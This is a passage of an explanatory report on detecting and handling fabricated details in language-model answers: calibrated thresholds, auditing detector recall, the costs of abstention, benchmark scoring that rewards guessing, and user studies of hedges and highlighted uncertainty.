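A threshold can keep the overall error rate under a limit while allowing a high error rate in one group of questions. If that group then makes up more of the questions, the overall rate can exceed the limit. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded it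 in any of 500 trials. They had defined difficulty by the same confidence score that the threshold used, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they defined it by another model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

Separate thresholds need enough data in every group of questions. The research group's hierarchical method arranges thresholds in a tree, with one for all questions at the top, then one for each subject, then one for each difficulty level within a subject. The system tries the most specific threshold first. If there was too little data to set that threshold, or the answer doesn't pass it, the system tries the next broader one. To keep the total chance of a failure at 5%, the method divides that 5% among the thresholds, so with five thresholds each gets 1%.

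The hierarchy met the 10% limit in every trial for both models, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Much of the safety came from answering fewer questions. A single threshold strict enough that the models answered the same number of questions protected the worst-off group about equally well. But an operator wouldn't know in advance how strict to make that threshold, while the hierarchy sets its strictness from calibration data.

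A threshold set with a safety margin can also hold despite some change in the data. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries, set thresholds to control omissions on one dataset and tested them on others. The measured violation rate stayed within its 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. The formal guarantee no longer applied, but the original thresholds had left a wide margin below the limit.

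### Limits for a system that checks repeatedly

A detector that checks the same piece of work many times needs a limit for the whole series. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents that play a crafting game or shop on a simulated website. After each of the first six rounds, a probe uses the agent's hidden state to score how likely the run is to fail. If the score exceeds that round's threshold, the system stops the run to save computation.

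The danger is stopping a run that would have succeeded. The group uses "recall" for the share of successful runs that pass all six checks, which differs from its usual meaning for alarms. A 90% recall target therefore allows the six checks together to stop 10% of successful runs, which is a 10% false-positive rate.

Setting each check's limit separately doesn't control how many good runs pass them all. Two checks that each pass 98% of good runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore used one part of the data to set thresholds for 46,656 combinations of per-round limits. On a second part, they found the combination that saved the most computation while keeping recall at least two percentage points above the target. They then tested that combination on the remaining 60% of tasks.

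Average recall on the test tasks was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in all 24 configurations, which combined two environments, three models and four targets. At the 90% target, the system saved 25% to 60% of the tokens the agents would otherwise have generated.

These are averages over 20 random splits, so recall in a single split could fall below the target. To certify a particular system, the group would freeze its thresholds and test it on new data. Certifying 98% recall takes at least 149 successful runs with none stopped, and 99% takes 299. The test tasks came from the same environments as the training tasks, and the researchers say a change in the data would require new probes and new thresholds. The approach could suit a probe that checks every name and date in a long answer, because the operator could cap the chance of any false alarm in a correct answer.

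### What to measure after launch

The share of details that the detector flags is the easiest figure to track, because measuring it requires no labels. With 72% recall, a 10% false-positive rate and a 5% base rate, the detector flags 13.1% of details. If that share rises to 20%, something has changed, but the share alone doesn't show what. The base rate may have risen to 16%, for example, or the false-positive rate to 17%.

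An operator can estimate the detector's precision by checking a random sample of flagged details. To estimate recall, the operator also has to check a random sample of unflagged details, because they include all the fabrications the detector missed. User complaints can't replace this second sample, since people report only the errors they notice.

Suppose the system produces 100,000 details a week and flags 13,100. Checks on the flagged details suggest that about 3,600 are fabricated. Auditors then examine 1,000 of the 86,900 unflagged details at random and find 16 fabrications, which implies about 1,400 in total. The estimated recall is

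3,600 / (3,600 + 1,400) = 72%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 16 errors. A 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 800 to 2,260, so recall could be from 61% to 82%. An audit of 100 details would have a 20% chance of finding no fabrications, in which case the operator might conclude that recall was perfect.

Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed fabrications are probably more common. They must then weight the results so that each range of scores counts in proportion to its share of all details. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a fabrication that the model has learned as fact may score no higher than a true detail. Separate samples for citations, long answers and new kinds of users can reveal failures that don't show in the overall figure.

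Auditors should check details against outside sources without seeing the detector's score, which could sway their judgment. If they wrongly mark even 0.5% of the correct unflagged details as fabricated, the estimated number of misses rises by about 430, and estimated recall falls from 72% to 66%. The system also has to store the original text and score before it deletes or rewrites anything, because otherwise a successful correction would look like a false alarm.

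The audited details, flagged and unflagged, can also be used to calibrate the next threshold, provided the operator weights them to match real traffic. A new model or prompt requires a fresh sample, and a technical change that users never see may require one too. In *Grounding Probes*, accidentally running the model at a different numerical precision from that used in training lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.16.

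## What does abstaining buy, and what does it cost?

Abstaining makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also discards correct ones. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop some of Llama-3.3-70B's answers to hard factual questions, the system gave 83% fewer wrong answers and 55% fewer correct ones, and half of the remaining answers were wrong.

### Coverage and risk

A system that uses selective prediction answers only when a confidence score is high enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the two standard measures for a system that receives N questions:

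coverage = questions answered / N

selective risk = wrong answers given / questions answered

*On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) formalized the trade-off for classifiers between coverage, the share of cases answered, and risk, the error rate among those answers. The table shows this trade-off for ten hypothetical answers, ranked from least to most likely to be fabricated according to the detector. Each row gives the result if the system answers everything down to that row and withholds the rest.

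| Detector score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | correct | 10% | 0% | 5 of 6 |
| 0.06 | correct | 20% | 0% | 4 |
| 0.10 | correct | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.15 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.22 | correct | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.31 | correct | 60% | 17% | 1 |
| 0.44 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 1 |
| 0.58 | correct | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.73 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 0 |
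| 0.91 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 0 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. In this example, the two highest-scoring answers are both wrong, so the system can withhold them without losing any correct ones. Removing every error would mean withholding half of the correct answers too, because one wrong answer scores only 0.15, below three of the correct ones. A stricter threshold can even raise the risk, as when cutting coverage from 60% to 40% removes two correct answers and no wrong ones.

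The area under this curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, here about 19%. It would be 40% for a detector that ranked the answers at random and 11% for a perfect one. The perfect detector's average is above zero because no ranking can reduce the risk when the system answers everything.

### Stopping the answer when a probe fires

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions. Their system stops the answer and returns something like "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passes the threshold. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the group's figures for attempts and accuracy.

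| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy of attempts | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% → 19% | 28% → 50% | 83% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% → 2% | 20% → 49% | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 30% → 8% | 19% → 38% | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% → 9% | 9% → 23% | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% → 11% | 6% → 11% | 87% | 71% |

The group concludes that a meaningful cut in hallucinations currently costs about half of the correct answers.

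Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 1,000 questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave 212 correct and 549 wrong answers without the monitor, and 96 correct and 95 wrong with it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points. The monitor removes 116 correct answers and 454 wrong ones, so using it scores better than not using it if L is above about 0.26. But if L is above about 1, refusing every question would score better still, because the 95 remaining errors outweigh the 96 correct answers. A fake court case in a legal brief surely deserves a penalty of more than one point. A stricter threshold might work better for legal users, but only if the probe can find a group of answers that are mostly right.

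The probe stopped 55% of correct answers here, compared with the 10% false-positive rate in the group's tests on long answers. Part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. The questions are also so hard that the model may be unsure even when it is right. In addition, the rule counts a high score on any token, including those outside the name or date that answers the question.

### Training a model to abstain

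Developers can also train the model itself to say that it doesn't know. The TruthRL method does this with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that earn a higher reward. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

Such a model is difficult to compare fairly with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second more correct ones, but this doesn't show which model is better at selecting which questions to abstain on. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

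The group therefore compares methods at matched coverage. They measure how many questions the trained model answers, set the threshold on the other system so that it answers the same number, and compare the error rates. They also split the selective risk at coverage c into separate parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c)·G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into correct ones, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30, including 24 it originally got wrong, and corrects a net five of the other errors. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 16%.

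Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, 84% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 59% for a threshold on the original model's token probabilities and 85% for a threshold on semantic entropy, so TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL still had a lower error rate than either threshold because its training had also improved the answers, with G_ans averaging about 5 percentage points.

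Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only for accuracy and put a threshold on the result. The table gives the average selective risk, with both thresholds using a probe on hidden states. R-Tuning and UCPO are other ways to train a model to abstain.

| Coverage matched to | Model trained to abstain | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
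| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The threshold's lead over TruthRL is small. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards, the threshold had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. All of that lead came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower.

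The threshold's clearer advantage is that an operator can move it anywhere along the risk–coverage curve, whereas a trained model has one operating point. The group tried to move TruthRL's operating point by changing its reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5. A model that followed these rewards exactly would answer when it was at least 25% sure in the first case and at least 75% sure in the second. But in eight of nine settings, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B answered 23% of one set of questions when training rewarded abstention and 19% when training penalized it, the opposite of the expected effect.

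Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains can only reduce its coverage further. Accuracy training often weakened the confidence signals in the model's own outputs, particularly for Llama-3.1-8B, so the probe's good results depended on refitting it to the trained model.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found a stronger case for training in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. Their models decide before answering whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. On math problems, reinforcement learning reached a macro F1 score of 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for a separate probe or adapter. (Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each of the two decisions, then averages the results.) Their probe used only the question, whereas Zhang and colleagues applied their threshold to a finished answer, so the two results are compatible. Training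 may help most when the system has to decide early. But macro F1 compares each method at its own rate of handing problems over, so it isn't equivalent to a test at matched coverage.

Training to abstain can also reduce a model's performance. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to output only the decision, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance on math and 20% on science, while models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it.

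### Giving up partway through a solution

Models that reason step by step may write thousands of tokens before reaching a wrong answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the system abandon a solution at any point. After each token, a small probe estimates

V = the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the text so far

The system stops when V falls below r⊥, the value of abstaining on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. For example, if an abandoned problem goes to another model that would solve it 40% of the time, r⊥ is 0.4, ignoring the resources the second attempt uses. To train the probe, the researchers ran the model on many problems and labeled every position in each solution by whether that solution's final answer was correct.

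They compared this rule with methods that decide once whether to abstain, before the model starts or after a fixed number of tokens. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition math problems, Phi-3 got 16% right without abstaining. When the system abstained on 90% of problems, accuracy on the rest was 64% with this rule and 34% with the best alternative. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 43% right without abstaining, the figures were 91% and 75%.

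That is a large improvement in ranking, but abstaining still loses many correct answers. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would solve 160 without abstaining and 64 with it.

Abstention is also less efficient when the model is usually right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, abstaining on 10% of problems raised the two models' accuracy from 87% and 88% to 92%, losing roughly one correct answer for each wrong one avoided. On SimpleQA, the probe on Llama-3.3-70B separated right from wrong answers much less well, but it avoided about four wrong answers for each correct one lost because most of that model's answers were wrong to begin with.

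The rule can stop too early, since a solution that looks poor may recover. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.3 and V is 0.25, so the rule stops. Suppose also that the next few lines will show whether the approach works, and that V is equally likely to rise to 0.5 or fall to 0. Waiting, and then abstaining only if V falls, is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 0.3 for stopping now. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates of V, the rule always does at least as well as never abstaining or deciding from the question alone. It is sure to match a decision at a later fixed point only if poor solutions can't recover before then.

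Deciding whether to abstain during a solution saves less computation than deciding before it starts. At 10% abstention, the rule that decided during the solution saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a probe that read only the question, and at 90% it saved 92% to 95% as many. Abstaining may save less when the problem is fabrication, because a model can invent a court case in a dozen tokens, with no long working beforehand for a probe to read.

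### Why models guess instead of abstaining

If a model rarely says "I don't know", the detector alone has to catch its fabrications. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests encourage models to guess rather than abstain. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while an abstention scores 0. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores.

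The group expanded the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

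Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the question itself, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule turned into exam instructions.

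The group tested the effect of scoring on four models. In the basic version, each model answered every SimpleQA question as usual. In the other, it answered twice and judged whether the two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The table gives shares of all 4,326 questions. The shares of wrong answers are differences between the group's published scores.

| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
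|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

All four models would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard with the check, even though it removed two thirds of the errors for three of them. GPT-5 lost about one in seven of its correct answers with the check, while Llama-3.3-70B lost more than half with the probe in Obeso and colleagues' experiment. The two models are very different, though, and the check needs an extra answer and a judging step for every question.

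Telling the models about the penalty helped, but not enough. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, still below the 0.28 it scored with the check alone. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

The experiment shows that the proposed scoring would favor a method that reduces errors, but not that training on such scores would teach a model to follow a stated target. TruthRL's results give some reason to doubt that it would, since large changes in the reward barely changed how often the models answered, though those models never saw the reward written in the question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, and that scoring answers only as correct, wrong or withheld has no category for a reply such as "I would guess 1912".

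### How current models make the trade

At least one prominent benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, already penalizes errors. In its net score, wrong answers count against correct ones and abstentions count as zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67.

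Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. GPT-5.5, an earlier leader in accuracy, had 57% accuracy and a net score of 20 in figures from Artificial Analysis, which implies wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it didn't get right. The question set has since changed, which may explain part of the difference, but newer models seem to answer more questions correctly and give wrong answers to a smaller share of the rest.

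When Gemini 4 Carbon fails to answer a question correctly, by contrast, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time. Otherwise it declines or gives a partial answer. If it gets 60% of all questions right, it gets less than 2% wrong. It would then score higher than Fable 5.2 if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 1.8 times the credit for a correct one. Neither model is better for every purpose, and a net score with a fixed penalty of 1 can't show which is better for legal research.

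Even LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 8%.

### What happens after a refusal

These experiments all end when the system abstains, but the user still needs an answer. Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs interact, and the model's answer is 70% likely to be right. If the patient responds to a refusal by asking an online forum that is right 60% of the time, abstaining has made a wrong answer more likely. If the patient calls a pharmacist instead, abstaining has helped. In Davidov and colleagues' terms, r⊥ should reflect the source that the user will actually turn to. None of these experiments measured where users went after a refusal, so an operator would have to find out from its own users. Naming a better source in the refusal may help users more than changing the threshold.

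Refusals also affect users who get an answer. Davidov and colleagues warn that people may come to assume that a system always abstains when it is unsure. That assumption would be badly wrong for the monitored version of Llama-3.3-70B, whose answers were right only half the time.

Refusals can fall more heavily on some topics than on others. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that Zhang and colleagues trained with TruthRL's standard rewards answered 73% of questions in TriviaQA but only 20% in PopQA. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate at least roughly equal to the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Models are therefore likely to fabricate more about people and places that few documents mention, and a detector that works well will withhold more answers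 about them. A user could get more refusals when asking about a small town's history than when asking about Paris. Withholding an answer is right if it would have been false, but a detector that treats unfamiliar names as suspicious will also withhold true answers.

Averages can hide such gaps. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives an example, though it involves refusals that Anthropic built in to prevent misuse, not refusals caused by doubt. Counting them as failures lowered Claude Fable 5's overall score on one company's set of tests only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but lowered its score on one of those tests, of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. An operator should therefore measure coverage, and the share of correct answers lost, separately for each topic and user group.

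### One doubtful detail in a long answer

Halting at the first suspicious token makes sense when the answer is a single name or date, but in a long answer it discards everything else as well. The table compares withholding the whole answer after any flag with withholding only the flagged details. It assumes answers with 20 independent details, of which 5% are fabricated, and uses the probe with 72% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

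| | Withhold the whole answer | Withhold only flagged details |
|---|---|---|
| Share of details the user sees | 6% | 87% |
| Share of those that are fabricated | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Under these assumptions, withholding whole answers removes nearly all the content without making the remaining details any more accurate. It would work better if fabrications clustered in the same answers, because one flag would then be evidence that other details in the answer were fabricated too.

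Abstaining also makes sense when the parts of an answer depend on each other. A wrong weight early in a dosage calculation makes the final dose wrong too, so the system should withhold the dose even if the detector flags only the weight.

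## Does it help to keep the answer and mark the doubt?

Marking a doubtful claim keeps the correct details that abstaining would discard, but the reader must then work out which marks are right. In experiments, marks have cut the share of wrong answers that people accept by up to a third, though one kind of highlighting may have raised it. Marks seem to help most when they are usually right and easy to check.

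### Four ways to express doubt

| Form | With the *Varghese* citation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" appears under every answer | Everything |
| Verbal phrase | "I'm not sure this case exists" | Usually one claim |
| Number | "27% chance that this citation is fabricated" | One claim or a whole answer |
| Highlight | The case name has a red background | Particular words |

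A general disclaimer needs no detector, but an internal detector lets the system attach any of the other three to a particular name or date, based on a measured score. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a probe that scores stretches of text, notes that readers can then check the doubtful claims instead of the whole answer. It also warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. With the probe from the earlier examples, about 1.6% of unmarked details would still be fabricated at a 5% base rate.

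The marks in the reader experiments below came from random assignment, token probabilities, other models or people, and never from a probe. The results therefore show how readers respond to marks in general.

### Why lower trust isn't enough

A useful experiment measures how much readers trust the system, how often they accept its wrong answers, and how often they accept its right ones. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and readers accept them all. If a warning then makes readers reject one answer in five at random, they reject two wrong answers and 18 right ones. Trust has fallen, but 10% of the answers they accept are still wrong.

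*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with cards that explained the risks of using language models for health information. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, the cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. The experiment did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones, so it doesn't show whether the fall in trust was an improvement.

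### Doubt in words

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) is an early test of verbal phrases that measured all three outcomes. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For two of the groups that saw AI answers, half the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

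First-person hedges raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, but that increase could be due to chance. People who worked without the AI system did best, at 74%, because the system was wrong so often.

In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. They accepted 67% of wrong answers when the system never hedged and 52% when it used first-person hedges, while acceptance of right answers stayed at about 90%. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

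The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The benefit must therefore have come from readers being more cautious overall, not from knowing which answers to doubt. The group that saw first-person hedges accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge (56%, compared with 67% in the group that saw no hedges). This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that hedging some answers didn't make readers trust the unhedged ones more. But general caution helps much less when a system is usually right.

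Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined whether readers can tell how confident a model is. Their 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

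The group then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their actual confidence. Readers thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation sounded surer. To simulate honest wording, the group kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. With these, readers were better at judging whether the model was right, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They had little besides the model's response to go on. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

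The wording of a hedge can greatly affect whether people rely on the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. A hedge that leads people to rely on an answer only 4% of the time is almost the same as abstaining. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, by contrast, people accepted more than 70% of hedged answers, which came with explanations and links. If an alarm has 27% precision, a detail it flags is 73% likely to be true, so "probably" would describe that detail better than "I'm not sure".

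### Highlighted words

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared highlighting with a disclaimer. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Half the advice was wrong by design. One group saw low-probability words in red or pink, and another saw a reminder to verify the information.

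In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and another saw each word shaded according to its token probability. The table compares the share of answers or advice that people accepted with and without each kind of mark. The figures for Bo and colleagues cover only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

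| Experiment and mark | Trust or related rating | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I’m Not Sure, But…*, first-person phrase | Lower willingness to use the system | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% |
| *I’m Not Sure, But…*, impersonal phrase | No clear change | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% |
| Bo and colleagues, disclaimer | Rated less helpful | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Bo and colleagues, highlighting | Rated less accurate and less helpful | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
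| Villavicencio and colleagues, one score | No clear change | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, highlighting | No clear change | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |

In the logic test, highlighting reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but their reliance on right advice fell by nearly as much, though that second drop could be chance. The plain disclaimer did better on this test. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, highlighting made them more accepting of the advice, but neither highlighting nor the disclaimer clearly helped them choose when to follow it.

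In the medical experiment, highlighting raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but barely changed accuracy. Perhaps an answer with only a few dark highlights looked reliable. Another group saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and their chance of opening a source link fell from 56% to 32%. Some people may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

Both experiments used token probabilities to choose which words to highlight, but these also drop when a model could phrase the same thing in several ways. A good probe might choose more relevant words to highlight.

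Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested much more accurate marks. Twelve people each completed 80 tasks in which they answered questions about fictional company documents with the help of AI answers, some of which contained planted errors. GPT-5 checked the AI answers against the documents and marked suspect sentences. The paper's results imply that GPT-5 flagged every sentence with a planted error and that 85% of its flags were right.

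People answered 78% of the questions correctly without highlights, 84% with highlights in one color, and 88% with separate colors for contradicted and unsupported claims. Adding explanations gave 87%. The differences among the three marked versions could be due to chance, but participants ranked the versions with more information as more useful. The study did not measure reliance on wrong answers separately from reliance on right ones. Participants could also open the documents with one click, and people checking a chatbot's claims about the world rarely have sources so close at hand.

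Warnings tailored to the answer also helped readers in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025). Readers who saw them were 81% accurate even when the answer contained many hallucinations, and they did better than readers who saw a standard warning or none.

Even accurate marks take time to read. In Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues' *QE4PE* (2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations. Some saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, a trained error detector, or corrections that other translators had agreed on. None of these highlights made the translators consistently faster, and editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted.

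Marking the supported claims instead of the doubtful ones can mislead readers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the question. People checked these answers about 25% faster and recognized right answers more accurately, but they were also more likely to believe wrong ones.

### Do a model's words match its confidence?

Hedges that a model writes itself may have little to do with its confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sample several answers to the same question and treat the model's confidence in a claim as high if the other answers rarely contradict it. They compare this confidence with how firmly the model worded the claim. A score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, and leading models typically score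 between 0.5 and 0.7.

Developers can train models to express their uncertainty more faithfully. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) add hedges to a model's sampled answers according to how much those answers vary, then train the model on the hedged answers. They aim to change how the model words its answers without changing which answers it gives.

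Wording that matches a model's confidence can still mislead. If a model gives the same false date every time, a test of that match gives it a high score for stating the date firmly. *SpanUQ* has the same problem, since uncertainty based on consistency is lowest for confident errors. *MetaFaith* (2025) therefore measures whether the words match the confidence separately from whether the confidence matches the accuracy.

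An operator can avoid part of the problem by having code outside the model choose the phrase or color based on the detector's calibrated score. The mark then matches the score, though the score may still be wrong. The model's text can also undercut the mark, for example by introducing a highlighted citation with "It is well established that".

### When most marks are false alarms

At a 5% base rate, the probe's precision is 27%, so nearly three in four marked claims are true. If errors are independent, a reader who checks three marked claims will find no errors 39% of the time, and one who checks five will find none 21% of the time. A reader who finds no errors could easily conclude that the marks are useless.

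Suppose a document has ten marked claims and an average of 2.7 are fabricated. A reader who checks all ten finds all the fabrications among them, but one who gives up after three finds only about 0.8 on average. The marks are still informative, because finding one fabrication takes about four checks among marked claims and 20 among claims chosen at random. But the reader sees a run of false alarms and doesn't see the 16 or so checks saved for each fabrication found. If 85% of marked claims were fabricated, the chance that the first three were all true would be only 0.3%.

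A direct test would vary the precision of the marks and record how long readers kept checking. None of these experiments did so, and published tests of this kind are hard to find, if any exist. The closest is an exploratory test by Kamei and colleagues. After the main experiment, the same 12 people completed 20 new tasks, ten of them with the marks deliberately reversed. Accuracy was 79% on those ten and 90% on the others.

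Wrong marks may therefore mislead readers, although the two sets of tasks used different questions. There was no clear sign that people checked less, and they opened the documents slightly more often than in the main experiment, though this could be chance. Twenty tasks may be too few for readers to lose patience, since professionals develop fatigue over much longer periods.

### When a mark is worth showing

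The results of *I’m Not Sure, But…* allow a rough estimate of when hedging helps. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.7. For impersonal hedges, the reductions were 15.2 and 11.7 points. If a share p of the marked answers is wrong, a first-person hedge does more good than harm when

harm of accepting a wrong answer / harm of rejecting a right one > ((1 − p)/p) × (3.7/8.4)

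The table shows the ratio of harms needed at different levels of precision.

| Precision of the marks | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 27% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 7% | 5.9 | 10 |

These ratios are approximate. They come from an exploratory analysis, leave out the time readers spend checking, and assume that readers respond to a mark the same way however often it is wrong. If readers learn to ignore marks that are usually wrong, hedging loses much of its benefit at low precision.

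Even so, a mark with 27% precision seems defensible when accepting a false claim does at least a few times as much harm as rejecting a true one and the reader can check the claim quickly, as when a researcher looks over a reading list. At 7% precision, a mark needs higher stakes to justify it, and repeated false alarms are more likely to make the reader stop checking. If such claims are harmless trivia, the system should usually leave them unmarked.

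At high stakes, hedging alone is too weak. People still accepted about half of the wrong answers that carried a hedge. If harm is proportional to the number of people who accept a wrong answer, hedging removed only 15% to 23% of it. In the earlier example with five possible actions, hedging would have to remove more than 28% of the harm to be the best choice at any level of stakes.

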